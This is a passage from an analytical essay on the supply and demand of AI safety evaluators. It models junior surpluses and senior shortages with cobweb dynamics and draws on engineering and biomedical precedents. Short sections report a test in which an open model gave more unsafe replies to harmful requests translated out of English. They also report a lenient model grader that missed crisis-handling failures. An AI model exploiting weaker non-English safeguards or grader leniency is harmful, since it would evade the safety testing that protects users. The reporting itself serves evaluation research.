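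Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Gaikwad gave it 75 harmful requests in English and machine translations of them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, then used another model to judge whether the replies were safe. Gaikwad excluded a further 25 requests involving copyrighted text because the model could not write fluent Yoruba song lyrics, so its failure to produce them was not evidence of good safeguards.

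None of the 75 English replies was unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 replies (9.3%) in other languages. If the model were equally safe in every language, a result this one-sided would occur by chance only about 0.13% of the time. That calculation treats the 375 replies as independent, although they answer the same 75 requests in five translations. But even if the same seven requests had drawn unsafe replies in all five languages, the chance of seven such requests against none in English would be below 1%.

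So the difference between English and the other languages is probably real, although no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba replies. However, it supports only part of Gaikwad's argument. All the requests came from an existing English benchmark, and software translated them and graded the replies. The experiment is evidence that safeguards can be weaker in other languages, which automated testing can detect once somebody thinks of translating the requests. It did not test whether automation would miss a harm that the benchmark left out.

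According to Gaikwad, it would count against the main claim if an automated attacker with an English-centred list found harms specific to other cultures as often as evaluators from those cultures do. Current models contain some information about many societies and could suggest additions to a list. But METR's staff did not find models' evaluation designs useful, which is a reason to doubt that such suggestions are dependable yet.

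Developers can also discover missing harms from incidents after a model's release. Gaikwad thinks this works best for English speakers, because incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. A scam that spreads by voice message in Swahili might harm many people before anyone adds it to a database that a developer reads.

If Gaikwad is right, automation changes which red-teamers employers need. Software would try the thousand variations of a known attack, while employers would still need people who know a place, language or profession well enough to recognise a new kind of harm there. Those people need not be experts in machine learning, so the work could open to new people, although a machine-learning specialist would still have to turn their observations into a test.

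### When models outgrow their graders

As models improve, fewer people can grade their answers. Many graduates can mark a first-year chemistry exam, but perhaps only a few dozen specialists can tell whether a new method of synthesis would work. A capable model's mistakes may also be subtle and well explained, so a grader who could not have solved the problem may prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one that is poorly explained. The number of people qualified to grade the hardest questions can therefore shrink even while training programmes add evaluators.

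The problem is smaller where a computer can check the answer, for example by running a program or verifying a formal proof. It is larger for laboratory procedures, medical advice and research plans, where a real check may take months or be unsafe.

Even good graders become less useful when a model makes few mistakes. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong answers that the grader rejects, and *f* the share of right answers that the grader rejects by mistake. The share of answers rejected, *m*, is then:

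*m* = *es* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wrong, and an expert rejects 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The expert will reject 13% of all answers, and only about a quarter of those rejections will be correct. An evaluator who reported a 13% error rate would make the model look much worse than it is.

Knowing the expert's own error rates makes it possible to correct the result:

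*e* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With the figures above, this gives (0.13 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 5%, the true value. But if the evaluator thought the expert wrongly rejected 12% of right answers instead of 10%, the estimate would fall to 1.7%. To measure *s* and *f*, evaluators can mix in answers that they already know to be right or wrong, but such answers are hardest to obtain in subjects where few people can judge the model.

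AI-assisted grading can make better use of the limited number of experts. A model can list the steps in an answer that look doubtful, so the expert can check those instead of reading every line with equal care. This helps most when the assisting model finds errors that the expert would have missed. If it misses the same kinds of errors that the tested model makes, it may direct the expert's attention away from them.

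Letting a model do all the grading saves more time, but the model may favour output from its own family. Keeman and Keeman could check for this because the messages in their study came from the same three families as the graders. They conclude that only Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured its own family. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave its family's messages 0.99 points more than the other two graders did, while GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each gave their own family's messages about 0.12 points less than the other graders did.

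Much of the 0.99 may be leniency that Gemini showed to every family, because its average score across all the messages was about 0.7 points above the average of the other two graders. Claude was about 0.6 points harsher than the other two overall but only 0.12 points harsher on its own family's messages. That could also be favouritism, or Claude's messages may have been good enough for all three graders to score them highly. These averages are not enough to show which explanation is right.

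Gemini's leniency would be dangerous in a safety test, whatever its cause. Gemini flagged failures in 9.7% of the replies to people in crisis, while Claude flagged them in 30.8%. A psychologist also scored 173 of the messages, and Gemini rated the handling of crises nearly two points higher than the psychologist did. The psychologist was the only human expert and had helped design the scoring scheme, so another expert might have judged some replies differently.

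Evaluators often average the scores of several models to cancel out their individual biases, but one lenient grader can still hide a failure. If two graders give a reply a 2 and the third gives it a 5, the average is 3, which passes a test that requires at least 3, while the median of 2 fails. Using the median does not help if two of the three graders tend to miss the same flaws.

Keeman and Keeman tried another solution, training a small open-weight model on scores they had corrected using the psychologist's ratings. It recognised 92% of crises, as judged by those corrected scores rather than by independent clinicians. The psychologist had rated about 200 messages, so a limited amount of expert time might be enough to calibrate a grader that can mark many thousands. But the grader can inherit the expert's biases. Experts would also need to rate new examples when chatbots began to fail in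 unfamiliar ways, so there would still have to be experts who can recognise those failures.

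## How long might it take for a surplus to form?

There seems to be no reliable forecast of when qualified evaluators will outnumber the jobs for them. Forecasters have struggled even with professions that governments count every year. Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn (2018), in *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, describe how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted in 2002, and again in 2008, that employment of petroleum engineers would decline. One national survey shows that it grew by 58% between 2003 and 2013. Then, around the time oil prices collapsed, the Bureau published a forecast of 26% growth between 2012 and 2022.

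The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* points out that changes of direction are usually harder to forecast than long-term trends, and that they show up in the data only years later. There are no official data on evaluators, but theory, past cases and some arithmetic give a rough answer. AI safety probably already has a surplus of junior technical candidates, while the shortage of senior evaluators could last into the 2030s.

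### How a shortage turns into a glut

People often choose a profession because it pays well today, but they finish training years later, when pay may have fallen. *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (Freeman, 1976) bases its model of the engineering labour market on this delay.

In an invented example, let *w* be engineers' pay in thousands of dollars, *a* the strength of demand, and *L* the training lag in years. Then:

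engineers wanted = *a* − *w*

engineers available = 10 + 0.8 × (pay *L* years earlier)

When *a* is 100, the market balances with 50 engineers at pay of 50. Suppose a boom raises *a* to 118. Nobody new has finished training, so employers compete for the same 50 engineers and pay rises to 68. The higher pay attracts students, and one lag later there are 64.4 engineers. Employers will hire them all only if pay falls to 53.6, which discourages the next group of students.

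| Time | Engineers available | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 50 | 50 |
| Start of the boom | 50 | 68 |
| One lag later | 64.4 | 53.6 |
| Two lags later | 52.9 | 65.1 |
| Three lags later | 62.1 | 55.9 |
| Eventually | 58 | 60 |

On a graph of supply and demand, these steps trace a cobweb-shaped spiral. Each swing is 0.8 times as large as the one before, so pay settles at 60. If students responded more strongly and this ratio were 1.2, the swings would grow.

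The first surplus forms one training lag after the boom, or about four years for an engineering degree. If employers still paid 68 then, they would want only 50 of the 64.4 engineers, leaving about 14 without jobs. The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* describes employers complaining of "shortages" and then, four years later, talk of a "glut". It adds that immigration softens the cycle because foreign engineers can arrive within about a year.

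A boom does not have to end this way. Syverson notes in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market* (1988) that if demand keeps growing, it can absorb each new group of graduates. In the example, if *a* had reached 132.4 by the time the 64.4 engineers were ready, pay would have stayed at 68.

### Do newcomers look ahead?

The students in Freeman's model naively assume that today's pay will last. Ryoo and Rosen found in *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004) that a model in which students partly anticipate future demand fits the US data reasonably well. A student who sees crowded engineering schools can guess that jobs will be harder to find in four years and choose another field.

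In the example, if all students correctly expected pay of 60, there would be 58 engineers one lag later and no glut. If half of the response came from such students and half from people who expected 68, there would be 61.2 engineers and pay would be 56.8. Pay would then fall only half as far below its long-run level as it would if everyone expected 68.

Ryoo and Rosen conclude that governments should not subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless they know more about the future than students and employers do. This is a serious objection to training evaluators for audits that no law yet requires. The objection is weaker where a law has already set the date of the first audits, as in Illinois, because the funder has a specific reason to expect demand.

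The job market is harder to predict for people who train for longer. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) examines what happened when the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) roughly doubled, from $13.7 billion in 1998 to $28.1 billion in 2004. Relative pay for biomedical scientists rose, and so did the number of people starting PhDs. A 1% rise in relative pay was associated with about 3.4% more new students in the same year, which suggests that students were responding to the job market at the time. Many of them finished just as funding stalled. From 2006, universities generally produced more new PhDs each year than there were new jobs in the field, and graduates spent longer in temporary research posts.

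Enrolment followed the number of funded places even more closely than it followed pay. Each additional place the NIH funded brought in about one additional student that year. The NIH funded both the training and much of the research that created jobs, so its budget drove the supply of researchers as well as the demand for them, but supply lagged demand by more than five years.

Similarly, the number of AI safety fellows depends mainly on how many places donors fund, because many fellowships reject more than nine in ten applicants. Even if half the applicants foresaw a surplus and stayed away, most programmes could still fill their places. Students' foresight would therefore do little to prevent a surplus, so funders would have to anticipate it.

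### Training lags from months to years

The cobweb model treats all engineers as alike, but evaluators reach different levels by different routes. The table assumes that someone decides to enter the field at the start of 2027.

| Route | Time needed | Ready for work |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship, for someone who can already program | A few months, plus the time to apply | Late 2027 |
| Experienced scientist or engineer changing field | Perhaps one to two years | 2028 |
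| Master's degree | One to two years from autumn 2027 | 2028 or 2029 |
| PhD | More than five years from autumn 2027 | 2033 or later |
| Senior evaluator, starting with a fellowship | Perhaps five years of work after the fellowship | About 2032 |

The figures for career changers and senior evaluators are guesses, because nobody seems to have measured how long either takes. Most of these jobs also don't require a PhD. But the differences in training time are large enough to matter. Few people in the table other than new fellows and the quickest career changers could be ready when the first Illinois audits begin in January 2028.

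Employers in related fields have long filled posts without waiting for people to finish a degree. In *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*, Bound, Braga and colleagues model firms that can hire new graduates, scientists and engineers from other occupations, or people from abroad. They estimate that computer scientists' pay in 2004 would have been 2.8% to 3.8% higher if US firms could not have hired more foreigners than in 1994. An evaluation organisation can hire in the same ways, except where a post requires residence or security vetting.

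If the boom in demand for evaluators began around 2023, the cobweb model would put the first glut of fellows in about 2024 and the first glut of senior evaluators in about 2028. The 2028 estimate is based on the assumption that demand stopped growing after the initial jump, but demand has kept growing.

### What followed earlier shortages

Petroleum engineering had a boom followed by a glut. Oil companies had hired few engineers since the early 1980s, and by the 2000s many of their staff were close to retirement. When high oil prices also encouraged exploration, starting salaries rose from $73,711 in 2008 to $91,275 in 2009, in 2014 dollars. Universities awarded 252 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 2003 and 1,383 in 2015, according to Lynn and colleagues.

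No glut came in 2013, when students who enrolled after the 2009 pay rise began to graduate, although the simplest cobweb model would predict one that year. In 2014, 95% of new graduates found jobs in the industry. Then oil prices fell, and only two-thirds of the 2015 graduates found jobs there. If that share applied to all 1,383 of them, the industry still hired about 920, well over three times the entire class of 2003.

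The training lag therefore made the industry vulnerable to a surplus, but a fall in demand determined when it began. In 2013, the current and former heads of petroleum engineering at Texas A&M University warned that graduates might soon outnumber jobs, after the number of first-year students had risen by 55% in one year. Employers continued to predict that they would need many more engineers.

In 2017 and 2018, technology companies complained of a shortage of specialists in deep learning, the technique behind today's generative models. That shortage has so far turned out differently. According to Stanford HAI, the United States and Canada produced 178 new AI PhDs in 2017, 362 in 2022 and 442 in 2024. The doubling between 2017 and 2022 is consistent with a training lag, since a PhD takes roughly five years.

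But industry hired 116 of the new PhDs in 2017 and 280 in 2022, so it absorbed most of the increase. Stanford HAI also reports that corporate investment in AI worldwide rose from $54 billion in 2017 to $361 billion in 2021, fell to $201 billion in 2023 and reached $582 billion in 2025. Industry still hired 278 new PhDs in 2023. Investment is a rough measure of demand for researchers, and PhDs are only a small share of the people who work with deep learning. Still, this looks like Syverson's case, in which demand grows fast enough to absorb the newcomers.

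ISC2, an association of cybersecurity professionals, has for years estimated a worldwide gap of millions of workers in the field. Critics reply that such estimates include people whom organisations say they need but have no budget to hire. A gap of that kind can persist while beginners fail to find work, and so can the unfunded need for evaluators.

These cases suggest watching demand more closely than the number of people in training. A large group of trainees is harmless while budgets grow, but it becomes a surplus within a year or two once budgets shrink.

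### Are there already more juniors than posts?

The growth rate in the 2025 count of AI safety workers was 21% a year, which would double the field in about 3.6 years. At that rate, the 600 technical posts in the count would grow by about 126 in the first year. Fellowship programmes expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. If only a fifth of them looked for technical posts, there would be 400 to 500 candidates, or between three and four for every new post.

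That comparison covers technical AI safety in general, and it overstates the surplus. It leaves out the openings created when people leave, and it counts some fellows twice because they are on their second fellowship. The field may have about 3,000 people instead of 1,100, which would mean about 1,640 technical posts if the technical share is the same. Growth may also be closer to 26% a year, the rate between the 2022 and 2025 counts. The table adds these corrections one at a time.

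| Assumption added | Openings per year | Newcomers | Newcomers per opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 126 | 400–500 | 3.2–4.0 |
| A tenth of staff leave each year | 186 | 400–500 | 2.2–2.7 |
| 11% of fellows are repeating | 186 | 356–445 | 1.9–2.4 |
| There are 1,640 posts, not 600 | 508 | 356–445 | 0.7–0.9 |
| Growth is 26%, not 21% | 590 | 356–445 | 0.6–0.8 |

The size of the field matters most. If it is as large as the higher estimates suggest, the apparent surplus disappears.

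However, the table also counts every opening as suitable for a newcomer, though employers say they mainly want people who need little supervision. If half of the 508 openings in the fourth row went to people with experience, 254 would be left for newcomers, or one for every 1.4 to 1.8 newcomers. The assumption that a fifth of fellows want technical posts is probably too low, since most of these programmes train researchers. Fellows also compete with graduates and career changers who never did a fellowship.

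Reports from employers also suggest a surplus. Two training organisations said that a research vacancy typically attracts dozens of qualified applicants. Each person applies for many posts, so the surplus is smaller than those numbers imply. Suppose 100 vacancies attract 30 qualified applicants each, and each person applies for 20 vacancies. The 3,000 applications come from 150 people, so 50 are left without a post.

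A surplus of juniors in technical AI safety is therefore more likely than not, though it may be modest. It probably includes people who want to evaluate models, since junior evaluators need many of the same skills, but there are no separate figures for them.

Such a surplus might not correct itself quickly. In the cobweb model, lower pay drives people away, but many people enter AI safety because they think it is important, and some would do a fellowship without a stipend. The National Academies also note that students may overestimate their own chances and enrol in PhDs even when typical prospects are poor. Biomedical students kept enrolling after the job market worsened, and graduates waited in temporary research posts for permanent jobs. People in AI safety could similarly wait in repeat fellowships.

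### The wider pool of programmers

Computer science is also going through a boom and bust. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) reports that US four-year colleges had 148,886 computer-science majors in 2018, 232,539 in 2024 and 206,442 in 2025. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that the decline continued this autumn, with enrolment in computer and information science, a slightly broader category, down by 12.4% at four-year colleges and by 10.4% among graduate students.

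The students who enrolled at the peak are now graduating into a weaker market. According to Stanford HAI, employment of US developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20% between 2022 and September 2025, while employment of older developers grew. One graduate interviewed by MarketWatch finished her computer-science degree in 2026 with $96,000 of debt and works as a cashier while she looks for a web developer job.

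The pattern extends beyond software. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

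This does not prove that AI caused the fall. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reports that the gap shrinks after controlling for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI, and that national surveys show a weaker pattern than the payroll data. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Both findings can be right, because a graduate who works as a cashier instead of a programmer still counts as employed.

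The weak job market matters more to the supply of evaluators than the fall in enrolment does. If one in a thousand of the 206,442 computer-science majors wanted to evaluate models, that would be about 206 people, close to the number who may now do the work worldwide. Even if enrolment fell much further, there would be enough potential beginners. Young programmers who cannot find ordinary jobs have more reason to apply for fellowships, which adds to the junior surplus.

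Some students are also moving towards AI. The number of US master's graduates in AI software and related fields rose by 82% between 2022 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Two-thirds of them were not US residents, so visa rules will affect how many can take jobs in the US. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes psychology and music students taking AI courses. A psychologist who understands language models could become a good evaluator, but would need more than one introductory course.

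The cycle could turn again, because students who avoid computer science this autumn would have graduated in about 2030. Aaron Reed, the head of a college that specialises in the subject, told MarketWatch that falling enrolment could eventually create a shortage of graduates. He has an obvious interest in higher enrolment, but the cobweb model also predicts a shortage if demand for programmers recovers.

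### How long until there are enough senior evaluators?

A surplus of juniors becomes a supply of seniors only if juniors get jobs in which they can learn. As an invented example, suppose employers want 90 senior evaluators and have 60, along with 120 juniors. Each year a fifth of the juniors' number become senior, and a tenth of the seniors leave. Employers replace every junior who is promoted. Then:

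seniors next year = 0.9 × seniors this year + 0.2 × juniors

The number of seniors rises from 60 to 78 after one year and 94 after two. If demand stayed at 90, a small surplus would form within two years.

Growth in demand changes the result. If the number of senior posts grew by 21% a year, after four years employers would have 122 seniors, twice as many as at the start, but would want 193. The number of unfilled posts would have risen from 30 to 71. Even if the number of juniors also grew by 21% a year, employers would never fill more than about 86% of their senior posts.

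If automation left employers with 60 juniors instead of 120, and demand for seniors stayed at 90, it would take seven years for the number of seniors to pass demand. If five experienced scientists or security specialists from other fields also became senior evaluators each year, it would take four years.

### Four scenarios

The dates below are rough judgements about when qualified people might outnumber jobs, not forecasts. "Junior" means having up to two years' relevant experience, and "senior" means being able to design evaluations and supervise others.

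| Scenario | Junior | Two to four years' experience | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present trends continue | Probably already | Around 2029 | Early 2030s at the earliest |
| Strong audit laws | Shrinking surplus from 2028 | Early 2030s | Mid-2030s, if at all |
| Donors cut funding | Larger surplus at once | Within one or two years | Possible within two years |
| AI designs good evaluations | Larger surplus at once | Within one or two years | Possible within two years |

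**Present trends continue.** In this scenario, Illinois is the only state that requires audits, donors' funding keeps growing, and AI systems run more tests but people still design them. Today's fellows who find jobs will have about three years' experience by 2029. Senior posts would stay hard to fill until growth in demand slowed. The best signal is the share of fellows taking a second or third fellowship. If it rises well above 11%, more people are waiting for jobs.

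Strong audit laws could delay a surplus, for example if Massachusetts passes its proposal for frequent risk evaluations and Congress later does something similar. The earlier base case of 33 full-time posts would include about 13 for people who design and interpret tests. In the example with 120 juniors, 13 extra senior posts would delay the surplus from two years to three. If all 33 posts needed senior people, the surplus would take five years to form, and permanent teams at every large developer would delay it further. Beginners would benefit only if auditors hired and trained them. Two details to watch are whether the final law requires risk evaluations or only compliance checks, and how much time it allows before the first audit. Illinois allowed about 18 months, which is long enough for a fellowship but not for training a senior evaluator.

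**Donors cut funding.** A change in the priorities of Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, could affect many employers at once, and under its present rules, METR could not replace lost donations with fees from AI companies. If employers could afford only 60 of the 90 senior posts in the example, the shortage would end immediately, and there would be a surplus of 18 a year later. In practice, frontier developers would probably hire many of the seniors, and juniors would suffer most. The most worrying sign would be donors cutting grants for jobs while still funding fellowships, because trainees would keep arriving as posts disappeared, much as they did in biomedical research.

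**AI designs good evaluations.** If models did this well enough for one senior evaluator to do the work of two, employers in the example would need 45 seniors instead of 90 and would have 15 too many. Cheaper evaluations might attract extra orders that use up some of the surplus. If METR's staff regularly used models' designs with only minor changes, that would be a sign that this scenario had begun. A fall in junior hiring alone would not be enough evidence, because employment of older workers can grow at the same time. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's employment index for software developers so far shows large declines among the youngest but growth among the older ones.
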